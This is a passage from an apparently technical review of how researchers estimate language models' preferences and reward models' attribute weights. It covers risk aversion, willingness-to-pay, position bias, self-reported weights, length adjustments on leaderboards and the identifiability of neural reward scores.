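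Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used this to measure attitudes to risk. They offered twelve language models pairs of investments, each with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ in per cent, and required a one-letter answer. They read the token scores of seven open-weight language models and sampled repeated choices from five closed ones. They assumed the utility function

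V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. For the open-weight language models, they regressed the difference in token scores on the differences in μ and in μ² + σ². The coefficient on μ gives the scale, κ, and β is a ratio of the two coefficients.

All twelve estimates of β were positive, from 0.003 to 0.011. For an investment with a return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 30, Qwen 3 (8B) would need about 0.2 percentage points of extra return to accept one more point of standard deviation, and Ministral 3 (8B) would need about 0.9. These trade-offs depend on the quadratic utility function, in which each extra point of standard deviation matters more than the last. Buchanan and Foster did not fit any other utility function, although their 17 levels of return and ten levels of risk would be enough to test several.

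Observing the scores removes sampling noise but not the error from assuming the wrong form of utility function. In the running example, a linear regression on the exact utility differences would still assign the same weight, 0.80, to every level.

A comparison of two sets of pairs suggests that the assumed relation is not quite right here either. Buchanan and Foster selected the pairs for their main estimates with a D-optimal design, then repeated the analysis with random pairs from the same pool.

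| Language model | κ, selected pairs | κ, random pairs | β, selected pairs | β, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.0033 | 0.0030 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.48 | 2.03 | 0.0045 | 0.0047 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.098 | 0.129 | 0.0114 | 0.0100 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.0079 | 0.0080 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.039 | 0.041 | 0.0091 | 0.0096 |
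| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.0048 | 0.0051 |

For every language model, κ is 7 to 47 per cent higher with random pairs than with D-optimal pairs, whereas the two would be about the same if the quadratic were exactly right. One explanation is that the difference in token scores grows less than proportionally when two investments are very different, as D-optimal pairs tend to be. The ratio β changes by no more than 12 per cent, so the estimates of risk aversion are much less sensitive to the design than the raw coefficients are, at least within this pool of investments.

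Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a known β and then estimated it from new pairs. They recovered 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045, and 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001. They report that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but each estimate is more than three of their reported standard errors from its target. The differences are small in practice. Because they trained the model on the same quadratic utility that the estimator assumes, the results show that the estimator works when that assumption holds. They do not test whether it holds for untrained language models. The quadratic explained over 99 per cent of the variance in the trained versions' token scores and between 89 and 98 per cent in the untrained ones. The scores contain no sampling noise, so the unexplained variance is due to the quadratic not fitting them exactly.

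### Ratios that go beyond the comparisons

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, estimated what Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro would pay for features of a hotel room. They adapted Masiero and colleagues' 2015 survey of human hotel guests and gave each language model 240 pairs of rooms to choose between. Five of the seven attributes had only two levels, such as a city or a harbour view, so the assumed form of the utility function could matter directly only for the floor and the price, and the study treated utility as linear in both.

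The estimated value of access to the hotel's club was HK$1,874 for Llama, HK$1,349 for GPT-4o and HK$849 for Gemini, compared with HK$437 for the human guests. Room prices ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200, so two rooms could differ in price by at most HK$1,600. No choice that traded only club access against price could therefore show that Llama valued access at HK$1,874. That estimate assumes that price has the same weight over the whole range and that the values of different features add up.

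The problem was far worse when Reusens and colleagues told the language models that the user was on a business trip and the company was paying. Gemini's estimated value of club access rose to HK$92,562, about 58 times the largest price difference in the survey. This was probably because the estimate is divided by the weight on price, which was close to zero. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so the logit had no finite estimates. Reusens and colleagues treat such cases as failures of the method and suggest checking for them before interpreting any value.

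Similar problems can affect the "exchange rates" between goods or human lives that Mazeika and colleagues estimated for language models in 2025. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) places that work among studies based on utility theory. An exchange rate is how many units of one good are worth as much as a given number of units of another, so it depends on how utility rises with quantity.

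Suppose a language model chooses to save ten people in group A over ten in group B 62 per cent of the time, which is a utility difference of 0.5, and that utility rises with the number of people, n, as 0.1 ln n in both groups. To offset this difference, the number saved in group B would have to rise from 10 to 1,484, so one life in A would appear to be worth 148 in B. A straight line with the same slope at n = 10 would require only 60 people, a rate of six to one. Both forms start from the same mild preference, so the larger rate comes from the very flat logarithmic curve. The analyst can trust that rate only if the comparisons include numbers in the thousands.

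### Position effects

Language models often choose an option because of its position in the list. The five models that Kireyev could not use picked the first option 88 to 100 per cent of the time. Reusens and colleagues found the same bias in small language models and left those models out of their main results.

Showing each pair in both orders is not enough to recover the weights. Suppose that, in a logit model, option A has a utility advantage of 1 and being shown first adds 3 to an option's utility. The language model then chooses A with probability 0.982 when A is shown first and 0.119 when it is shown second. From the average, 0.551, an analyst who ignored position would infer an advantage of only 0.20. Including an intercept for the first position, as Kireyev did, gives the correct value of 1 if the position effect is the same in every pair.

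Buchanan and Foster found that the pull of the first option varies between pairs. In Qwen 3 (14B), for example, it weakened as the average risk of the two investments increased. Fitting one intercept for all pairs could therefore make the attributes appear to matter more at high risk, where position interferes less. Token scores allow a better correction. For each pair, take the first option's score minus the second's in both orders, subtract one difference from the other, and halve the result. This removes a position effect of any size, as long as it adds to the scores in the same way in both orders.

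Position mattered most when the options were close in value. Buchanan and Foster counted how often the seven open-weight language models picked the option in the same position after the order was reversed. This never happened when one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14 per cent of pairs that required a trade-off and in 42 per cent of pairs designed to have equal utility. The near-even choices that are best for estimating weights are therefore also the most affected by position.

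### Whether one utility fits every type of question

If a language model's relative preference between the same two options changes with the type of question, changing the form of the utility function cannot fix the utility model, just as it cannot account for cyclic preferences. Two tests by Buchanan and Foster give conflicting evidence.

The choices were largely transitive. When they preferred A to B and B to C, eleven of the twelve language models also preferred A to C at least 95 per cent of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 86 per cent of the time. A single score per option is therefore a good description of the models' answers to pairwise questions in a fixed format.

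But adding a third investment that was worse than both originals often changed the odds of choosing one original over the other, which Luce's axiom rules out. Buchanan and Foster score each comparison from 0 to 1, where 1 means the odds didn't change. Average scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 0.12 for Gemma 4. For a single comparison, a score of 0.12 means the odds shifted by a factor of about 15. Such a shift usually leaves the ranking of the options unchanged but changes the size of the utility difference between them.

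Changes of wording can be just as disruptive. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same investments in a compact table instead of sentences, the estimated β for Llama 3.1 (8B) fell by a factor of 60, from 0.0091 to 0.00015. The most and least risk-averse language models in the main experiment differed by a factor of less than four. The estimates for most other models changed much less with the new format. When Reusens and colleagues cut the description of the benefits of club access, its estimated value roughly halved.

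Asking for reasoning before the answer also changes the weights. In Kireyev's hotel questions, it lowered the value of a review point from $1,020 to $147 for Phi-4 Mini and from $462 to $281 for GPT-5.4 Nano. The change for Phi-4 Mini is larger than any plausible error from using a logarithm instead of a straight line. Kireyev nevertheless found that utilities estimated from pairs predicted the choice among five hotels 42 to 52 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The weights therefore apply in part to other types of question, but an analyst should report the exact wording and type of question along with the form of the utility function.

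### Comparing reported weights with inferred ones

A researcher can also ask a language model how much each attribute counts and compare the answer with its choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with preferences they had created. They invented 100 characters and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes of one kind of option, such as flats or refrigerators. Each character always chose the option with the higher weighted sum, so the rule was linear and had no random error.

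Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then collected 50 new choices per character and inferred the weights by logistic regression. The inferred weights correlated with the original ones at .84 and .87, so the training had largely worked. They also asked each model to consider further pairs and report how heavily it was weighting each attribute. These reports correlated with the inferred weights at .54 and .50. Before training, the correlations were close to zero (.10 and −.01), which rules out guesswork based on what people usually want.

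The regression had the same linear form as the rule behind the training choices, so a wrong form is less of a concern here than in most studies. It could still matter if the language models learned something other than the rule, such as a threshold that happened to agree with most of the 50 examples. Estimation error also lowers the correlation. If a fifth of the variance in the inferred weights were error, a perfectly accurate report would correlate with them at only .89.

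Plunkett and colleagues then trained the language models to report the weights of half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. The regression was the same before and after training, so the assumed utility function is unlikely to explain the improvement. In a further experiment, training also made the models' reports of preferences they already had more accurate. The form of those preferences is unknown, so the absolute size of any correlation is harder to interpret.

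### When an accurate report looks inaccurate

To see how much assuming the wrong form of utility function can matter, suppose a language model chooses flats by four attributes, each with levels 1, 3 and 5. It prefers a middle floor to a high or low one. When asked how much each attribute matters, it correctly reports the difference in utility between that attribute's best and worst levels. An analyst fits a linear utility function to exact utility differences, with all pairs of levels equally common and each attribute varying independently.

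| Attribute | Utility at levels 1, 3 and 5 | Reported importance | Linear weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural light | 1.8, 4.2, 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Floor | −3.2, 0, −3.2 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Ceiling height | 0.4, 1.2, 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Storage | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The correlation between the reports and the linear weights is only .23, although every report is correct. If the floor were left out, the correlation would be exactly 1. The curvature in natural light doesn't lower it here because the pairs are symmetrical around level 3, but the linear weights don't reflect the floor's importance at all. On a scale from −100 to 100, like the one Plunkett and colleagues used, the language model also couldn't report that the middle is best.

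A linear regression can also make an inaccurate report look accurate. If a language model reports a constant weight for price but ignores price below some threshold, the regression may estimate a weight that matches the report.

Freedman and Toni made a similar comparison for single decisions. They asked four families of language model, each with and without extended reasoning, to choose between two drugs, policies or software packages and name the most important attribute. Each option had four attributes at a low, medium or high level (coded as −1, 0 and 1). They fitted a linear logit to one set of choices and used it to predict another. They treated the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice as the one that actually drove the decision.

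The logit predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices correctly, but the attribute the language models named matched the logit's only 61.0 per cent of the time. When Freedman and Toni replaced one attribute of the drugs with an irrelevant one, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the language models named it in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. They conclude that language models have systematic priorities but limited ability to describe them.

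The figure of 61 per cent probably understates the agreement. When the logit predicts the wrong choice, its main attribute supports the option that the language model rejected, so it cannot match a reason that the language model gives for its actual choice. If none of the wrongly predicted cases match, agreement in the 80.4 per cent of cases predicted correctly is 61.0/80.4, or about 76 per cent.

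The coding of levels could cause further disagreement, because it assumes that going from low to medium adds as much utility as going from medium to high. Suppose safety follows the running example, adding 2.4 from low to medium and 0.8 from medium to high, while efficacy adds 1.2 at each step. A linear fit would give safety about 1.5 per step. If the chosen drug is high on both attributes and the other is medium on both, safety would be the driver according to the logit. But safety actually contributes 0.8 and efficacy 1.2, so a language model that correctly named efficacy would count as wrong.

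Freedman and Toni report that the overall pattern persisted with other behavioural models, so the coding is unlikely to explain the whole gap. They also checked how the choice changed when they removed an attribute or set it to the same level in both options, which tests the attribute's influence without assuming a utility curve. Researchers who want to test self-reports could ask about the value of a specific change, such as going from medium to high safety, which can be measured directly from choices.

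## Reward models built on named attributes

Unlike a hotel room on a website, a chatbot's answer does not come with a list of attributes, so a developer who wants to estimate attribute weights for answers must first decide which properties to measure and how. A reward model built on these measurements is an ordinary choice model, with named attributes and an explicit utility function. A wrong functional form can therefore distort its weights, just as it can distort weights estimated from a survey of train passengers.

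### From ratings to a reward

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, built reward models of this kind in four steps:

1. A language model reads the prompt and the response and rates the response from 1 to 10 on 13 features, such as helpfulness, factuality and readability, with a separate question for each. The response's length is a 14th attribute.
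2. The developer standardises each attribute by subtracting its average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. For each pair of responses, the developer subtracts one set of standardised scores from the other.
4. A logistic regression of people's choices on these differences gives one coefficient per attribute. A penalty keeps the coefficients small, and cross-validation sets its strength.

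The reward for a new response is the sum of its standardised scores, each multiplied by its coefficient.

One of their examples is a question about what a person can create with Java programming. One response says that Java is designed for creating applications that run on a computer, and the other is the single word "Robots". The table gives the scores that GPT-3.5 assigned for five of the attributes.

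| Attribute | Coefficient | Difference in standardised score | Contribution to utility difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.187 | 2.26 | 0.42 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Attention to context | 0.043 | 2.36 | 0.10 |
| Readability | 0.184 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The contributions add up to 0.93, so on these five attributes alone, the model predicts that people would choose the full sentence with probability 0.72. Helpfulness has the largest coefficient, but factuality contributes most because the responses differ by eight rating points on factuality and only two on helpfulness.

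### What standardising does to a weight

The developer assumes a linear utility function by subtracting the scores. A rise in factuality from 2 to 3 then adds as much utility as a rise from 8 to 9, although readers may care far more about the last error in a good answer than about one of many errors in a very poor one. Standardising the scores doesn't change this because it only shifts and rescales them. A language model also produced the ratings, so the step from 8 to 9 need not represent the same improvement as the step from 2 to 3. A curve fitted to the ratings would therefore reflect both how much readers value each improvement and how the model assigns scores.

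Standardising changes the unit of each coefficient, which becomes the weight of one standard deviation. The scores that Go and colleagues print for their examples can be used to convert this to a weight per rating point. One point equals 0.35 standard deviations for helpfulness and 0.49 for detail, so the weight per point is 0.086 for helpfulness and 0.116 for detail. Detail therefore has the larger weight per point, although helpfulness has the larger standardised coefficient. Standardised coefficients would also change if the responses in the data varied more or less.

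The coefficients also depend on which language model does the rating. Go and colleagues repeated the procedure on the same dataset with Flan-T5-XL, a smaller model.

| Attribute | Coefficient with GPT-3.5 ratings | Coefficient with Flan-T5 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Attention to context | 0.043 | 0.420 |

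The sign on readability probably changes because most of the ratings rise and fall together. This makes the attributes' separate effects hard to estimate, so small differences in the ratings can change the weights. People's tastes can't explain the change, because both columns describe the same human choices.

A small coefficient is therefore weak evidence that an attribute is unimportant. With Flan-T5 ratings, helpfulness has a coefficient of 0.037. Yet when Go and colleagues picked the best of 16 responses by the helpfulness rating alone, Claude 2 preferred the pick to a random response 71 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when the pick was based on all 14 attributes.

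### Letting a language model find the attributes

Go and colleagues chose their features by hand and suggested that language models might eventually discover them. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) introduces a method for doing this. A language model reads pairs of options, lists reasons for choosing each one, and condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named attributes. It then judges which option in a pair has more of each attribute, and a Bradley–Terry model turns these judgments into scores. For each attribute, a regression finds the direction in a text embedding (a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text) that best predicts the scores. A person's utility is linear in an option's position along these directions.

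The researchers tested the method in two preregistered experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449. Each person made 20 choices, and they measured how well a model fitted to 19 of these choices predicted the remaining one. Some participants also corrected the model's guesses about their tastes, by keeping or removing each one or by rating the attribute on a five-level scale.

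| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered attributes instead of random directions | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Adding keep-or-remove corrections | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Adding five-level corrections | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

All the gains in accuracy are statistically significant, and the one loss is not. The comparison with random directions is a fairly easy test to pass. Principal components, the unnamed directions along which the options vary most, predicted film choices about as well as the discovered attributes did.

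The keep-or-remove corrections for films didn't improve the predictions, but participants still clearly preferred the corrected summary of their tastes. This is a concern for anyone who plans to validate weights by asking people whether they look right, because people can endorse weights that are no better at predicting what they choose.

The meaning of a "linear" utility depends on how the attribute scores are produced. Suppose the attribute is length, and the language model distinguishes 200 words from 100 as reliably as 400 from 200. The Bradley–Terry score then rises by the same amount each time the length doubles. A utility that is linear in this score is therefore logarithmic in the number of words, even if no one chose that form deliberately.

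The evidence for chatbot answers is weaker. Wojtowicz and colleagues found 15 attributes for them, including conciseness, structure and depth, but these captured only 6 per cent of the variation between options, compared with about 15 to 17 per cent for dilemmas, films and wines. The attributes also overlapped more, and the researchers did not run an experiment with people on this type of choice.

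Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, also start from a language model's reasons but use its silences too. If the items in a pair differ by Δ on some attribute, their model gives the probability that the language model mentions the attribute as

σ(ln(2 cosh Δ) + γ),

where σ is the logistic function and γ measures how readily the language model brings that attribute up. The logarithm is close to the absolute value of Δ when the difference is large, so an attribute that goes unmentioned probably differs little between the items. If the language model does mention it, the probability that it names the first item as stronger is σ(Δ + β), where β is a position bias. The method discards attributes whose scores are mostly estimation error.

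They tested this on 200 synthetic cover letters with 16 planted attributes. Their method found all 16, whereas a language model asked to read the whole set missed some and merged others. They kept the attributes almost uncorrelated with each other and limited their correlation with length. In real answers, attributes are usually more correlated, so recovering them is likely to be harder.

### Evaluators whose criteria don't add up

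Even with the right attributes, a reward model needs a rule for combining them. In simulations by Kitch and Shah, their flexible method outperformed linear regression when evaluators multiplied the criteria (Cobb–Douglas) or counted only the criterion with the lowest weighted score (Leontief), and its advantage grew with more data.

For both kinds of evaluator, linear regression stopped improving at about 400 ratings. Under Leontief preferences, its average error was 1.2 times the flexible method's when both used 50 ratings, and more than 13 times when both used 1,000. A linear model with equal weights gives the same total to an answer that scores 5 for accuracy and 1 for clarity as to one that scores 3 for both, but the Leontief evaluator rates them 1 and 3.

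Kitch and Shah also found strong interactions in 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Raising one criterion by a point added about 0.4 to the overall rating when the other criteria were at 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they were at 3 or 4. An exactly linear model had the highest error of all the versions they tested on held-out reviews.

These are ratings, but a reward model usually learns from choices. Curvature in a rating may come from how people use the scale. If weak papers average a rating of 2 and strong ones a rating of 6, gains of 0.4 and 1.2 are both 20 per cent, and an analyst who took logarithms of the ratings would find no interaction. Pairwise choices avoid this problem if the assumed error distribution is right, because the choice probabilities then determine the size of utility differences. To use the method on choices, a developer would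 have to put the unknown function inside the logit, and could compare two combinations of scores only if a chain of comparisons connects them.

### Three ways to enter response length

Leaderboard developers have studied length more than any other attribute, because both people and language models tend to choose longer answers. If two responses have lengths a and b, a model can include the raw difference, a − b, or transform it.

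AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, added the term

c × tanh((a − b)/s),

where s is the standard deviation of the length differences between the two models and c is a coefficient. The function tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. They chose it because they expected large differences in length to have strongly diminishing returns.

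Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers. In a post that first appeared as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, used

c × (a − b)/(a + b).

They argue that answers of 500 and 520 tokens are about equally long but answers of 20 and 40 are not. Their length term is 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. They treat the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages the same way. They report that length had by far the largest effect.

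A utility function that gives each response its own value, v(a), can produce either term only if that term equals v(a) − v(b). Such differences add up, so the term for 400 words against 100 must equal the sum of the terms for 400 against 200 and 200 against 100. The table shows whether this holds for c = 1 and s = 200.

| Length term | 200 v. 100 | 400 v. 200 | Sum of the two | 400 v. 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
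| Raw difference | 100 | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Difference in logarithms | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.600 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.462 | 0.762 | 1.224 | 0.905 |

Only the raw difference and the difference in logarithms pass. More generally, among continuous functions of a − b, only multiples of a − b add up in this way, and among continuous functions of a/b, only multiples of its logarithm do. Dubois and colleagues checked that their term changes sign when the responses are swapped, as a win rate requires, but this is a weaker condition.

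The Arena term is nonetheless close to a logarithm, because

(a − b)/(a + b) = tanh(½ ln(a/b)).

When one response is twice as long as the other, the length term is 0.333 and half the difference between the natural logarithms of the lengths is 0.347. When it is ten times as long, the values are 0.82 and 1.15. So for most pairs, a coefficient c implies a utility of roughly (c/2) ln a, where a is the response's length, and each doubling of length has the same effect. For very unequal pairs, the weight of a token also depends on the length of the other response. An extra token in a 400-token answer adds 36 per cent less to the term when the other answer has 100 tokens than when it has 400.

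The AlpacaEval term is different because the baseline is fixed. For any one instruction, b is constant, so c × tanh((a − b)/s) depends only on a and is a valid utility function as long as the baseline stays the same. The function is S-shaped and steepest at the baseline's length. One standard deviation away, the weight of an extra word falls to 42 per cent of its maximum. If the benchmark switched to a baseline with shorter answers, the steepest part of the curve would move to that shorter length, although the judge's preferences would be the same. The coefficient c also differs between the chatbots being evaluated, even though the same judge compares them all.

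A model that used the AlpacaEval term to compare many responses with each other could predict cycles. Suppose c = 4 and s = 200, and three responses of 100, 200 and 400 words have quality values of 0, −1.6 and −4.4. The 200-word response beats the 100-word one, and the 400-word response beats the 200-word one, each with probability 0.56, but the 100-word response beats the 400-word one with probability 0.69. No reward model that gives each response a single score can reproduce this cycle. A developer moving a length adjustment from a leaderboard into a reward model should use a function of one response's length, such as ln a.

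None of the four terms has a peak, so none can represent readers who want more detail up to a point and then lose patience. A squared term in ln a, or a separate effect for each range of lengths, is enough to test for a peak if the pairs have varied midpoints. The compositional model can represent a peak indirectly because it includes both the token count and a rating of whether the response is too long for the question. Utility can therefore rise with length until that rating starts to fall.

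### What setting the length difference to zero does

Dubois and colleagues adjust win rates for answer length by fitting a model to the judge's choices, then predicting those choices with the length term set to zero. Before the adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent depending on whether it was asked for concise or verbose answers. After the adjustment, it ranged from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

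For a chatbot whose answers are nearly all shorter than the baseline's, a length difference of zero lies outside the data, so the assumed curve determines the correction for length. Suppose the answers are typically one standard deviation shorter, and that around this length the log-odds of winning rise by 0.3 per standard deviation. Correcting to equal length then adds 0.3 to the log-odds with a straight line and 0.54 with a tanh curve that has the same slope at that point. If the answers are typically two standard deviations shorter and the slope there is also 0.3, the straight line adds 0.6 and the tanh curve adds 4.1, which would raise a 27 per cent chance of winning to 96 per cent.

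In practice the correction would be smaller, because Dubois and colleagues put a weak penalty on c. They added it to stop developers from gaming the benchmark by shortening answers to questions their chatbot handles badly, so that the model would attribute the losses to length. The example shows why a penalty is useful even when no one is gaming the benchmark.

Human judgements suggest that the adjustment can go too far. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares win rates for GPT-4 answers written under three instructions.

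| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human judges | Language model judge | Language model judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Improve quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The unadjusted rates are within about 5 points of the human ones, while the adjusted rates are off by 7 to 24 points and put the quality-enhanced answers below the merely detailed ones. The adjusted rate is meant to estimate what people would choose if the answers were equally long, so it needn't match what they actually chose. But the gap suggests that much of what the adjustment removed was content that people valued. The higher correlation with Chatbot Arena gives the adjustment only limited support, because it compares whole chatbots, and a correction can improve their ranking while misranking different versions of one chatbot's answers.

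*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* proposes comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. With this matching, the language model's win rates for the three instructions were 28.4, 55.4 and 57.8 per cent, compared with human win rates of 29.6, 56.0 and 58.9 per cent. Matching makes the length term nearly zero under any utility curve, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a curve for length. But matched pairs can't be used to estimate the weight of length, just as choices between trains with equal fares can't be used to estimate the weight of money.

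Regression adjustments remain in use. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and five levels of sentiment to the Chatbot Arena method, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* described a leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Chatbot Arena's successor added two terms to its Bradley–Terry model in May 2026 for battles that begin in the middle of a conversation. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage of models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

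### When quality varies with length

A coefficient on length shows how choices vary with length in the data. It doesn't show what would happen if someone made an answer longer. Suppose readers dislike length in itself, with a weight of −0.4 per hundred words because reading takes time. Longer answers also tend to contain more useful material, which adds 2.4x − 0.2x² for an answer of x hundred words. If the model measures only length, the analyst finds the sum of the two,

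2x − 0.2x²,

which is the utility function of the running example. The analyst correctly predicts that people will choose typical 500-word answers over typical 300-word answers, a utility difference of 0.8. But padding a 300-word answer to 500 words without adding any content would lower its utility by 0.8. The fitted curve has the right shape for predicting choices among answers like those in the data, and it even has a peak at 500 words, yet it gets the sign of the padding effect wrong.

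No test of functional form can detect this, because the curve fits the choices perfectly. More data of the same kind won't help either. Setting the length term to zero is the opposite mistake, because it denies longer answers credit for their useful material as well as their length.

Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem. In their example, a step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. They planned randomised trials to separate the two effects. Arena gives a similar warning about sentiment, because cheerful answers may also be better.

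Adding quality ratings to the model helps only as far as the ratings are good. In the compositional model with GPT-3.5 ratings, length still has a coefficient of 0.101 when ratings for detail, factuality and helpfulness are included. This could reflect a preference for longer answers, or aspects of quality that the ratings missed. If GPT-3.5 rates longer answers higher, the coefficients on its ratings include part of the effect of length.

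The coefficient is also hard to interpret as the effect of an edit, because it describes a change in one attribute while the others stay the same. Adding a hundred words to an answer usually changes its detail, its readability and the rating of whether it is too long. To predict the edit's effect, a developer would have to rate the new version on every attribute and compare the two versions' total scores. To test the prediction, the developer could have a random half of a set of answers rewritten to be longer without adding facts, then ask people to choose between the rewritten and original versions.

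## Neural reward models and optimisation

Most developers of reward models don't name any attributes or write down a utility function. The neural network they train still has a functional form, but they can't see it, and its errors matter more once they use the network's scores to train a language model.

### Scores that compare only within a prompt

If r(prompt, response) is the network's score, the usual training loss is

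−ln σ(r(prompt, preferred) − r(prompt, rejected)).

Adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves this loss unchanged, as *From Approximation to Emergence* proves, and the constant can differ from one prompt to the next. Suppose a reward model gives scores of 1 and 2 to two answers about the capital of France, and 6 and 7 to two essays on the French Revolution. A second model that gives 11 and 12 to the answers and 6 and 7 to the essays has the same loss. Nobody compared an answer with an essay, so the data can't show which should score higher.

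Any trained network will rank responses to different prompts, because it computes all its scores with the same coefficients, but that ranking depends on how the network generalises from one prompt to another. A model that scores responses separately for each user has the same limitation. A constant added to all of one user's scores cancels when two of those scores are compared, so a higher score for one user than for another is not evidence that the first user is more satisfied.

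The constants are harmless when a developer only chooses among responses to one prompt. They can mislead a developer who discards every response below a fixed score or averages scores over different sets of prompts.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues for asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts, because such responses tend to differ more in value, which makes the labels more accurate. These comparisons would also fix the constants relative to one another. But it is unclear what it means to prefer a correct answer about a capital city to a mediocre essay. Some annotators might judge how well each response answers its own prompt, while others might judge which text is more useful, and the constants would depend on how many annotators did each.

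### A straight line in learned features

The final layer of a reward model is usually linear, meaning that the score is a weighted sum of numbers called features. The earlier layers compute these features, which need not match any attribute a person would name. One feature might rise with answer length up to 300 words and then stay flat, while another might respond to length only in answers that contain code. A score that is linear in the features can therefore be strongly nonlinear in length.

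In the running example, a network whose features are x and the amount by which x exceeds 3 could reproduce the earlier piecewise linear fit as

1.2x − 0.8 × max(0, x − 3).

A real network learns its features during training. The architecture limits which curves are possible, and the data determine the score differences between the responses that people compared. Many curves may fit those differences equally well, and regularisation, such as penalising large coefficients or stopping training early, favours some of them. The developer's choices of architecture, data and regularisation therefore shape the utility function, even though the developer never explicitly chooses a form such as a quadratic or a logarithm.

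With enough data, a flexible neural network can learn the right curve without being given a formula, and so avoid the errors that a straight line makes within the range of the data. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if some Bradley–Terry score matches the true choice probabilities and the network can represent it, minimising the loss recovers the true probability for essentially every comparison that can occur in the data. In the running example, the linear model's errors of 10 and 12 percentage points would disappear.

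The proof covers choice probabilities for the kinds of pairs people compared. More data of the same kind won't help a developer who wants to know how much weight people give to an answer's length, who suspects that annotators overlooked something, or whose language model has begun to write answers unlike any in the data.

### Reading weights from the scores

To find out how much length affects a reward model's scores, a researcher can score many responses and regress the scores on length. Alternatively, the researcher can lengthen responses, altering as little else as possible, and measure how the scores change.

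A regression across prompts mixes differences between the prompt constants into the estimated effect of an attribute. Suppose an extra hundred words adds 0.2 to a response's score on any prompt. Answers to factual questions average about 100 words and essays about 500, and the essays score 4 points higher for reasons unrelated to length. Comparing the two averages gives an estimate of (4 + 0.8)/4 = 1.2 points per hundred words, six times the effect within a prompt. Giving each prompt its own intercept removes this bias. Comparing a response with a rewritten version of it also avoids the bias, because both respond to the same prompt.

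*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) compares regression with rewriting for attributes that a response either has or lacks. For such an attribute, the regression reduces to the difference between two average scores. Rewriting has its own weakness, which is that language models also make unrequested changes. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos. Reber and colleagues therefore have it rewrite each response to change the attribute, then rewrite the result to change it back, and they compare the two rewrites. Typos are corrected in both, so they no longer affect the difference.

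Reber and colleagues tested the double rewrite by adding typos to film reviews that start with a vowel. A reward model should give lower scores for the typos but not for the vowel. As the share of misspelled words grew, the difference in averages and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while the double rewrite stayed near zero. On leading reward models, the difference in averages gave much larger effects than the double rewrite for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent preference for longer answers may be an artefact of using the difference in averages.

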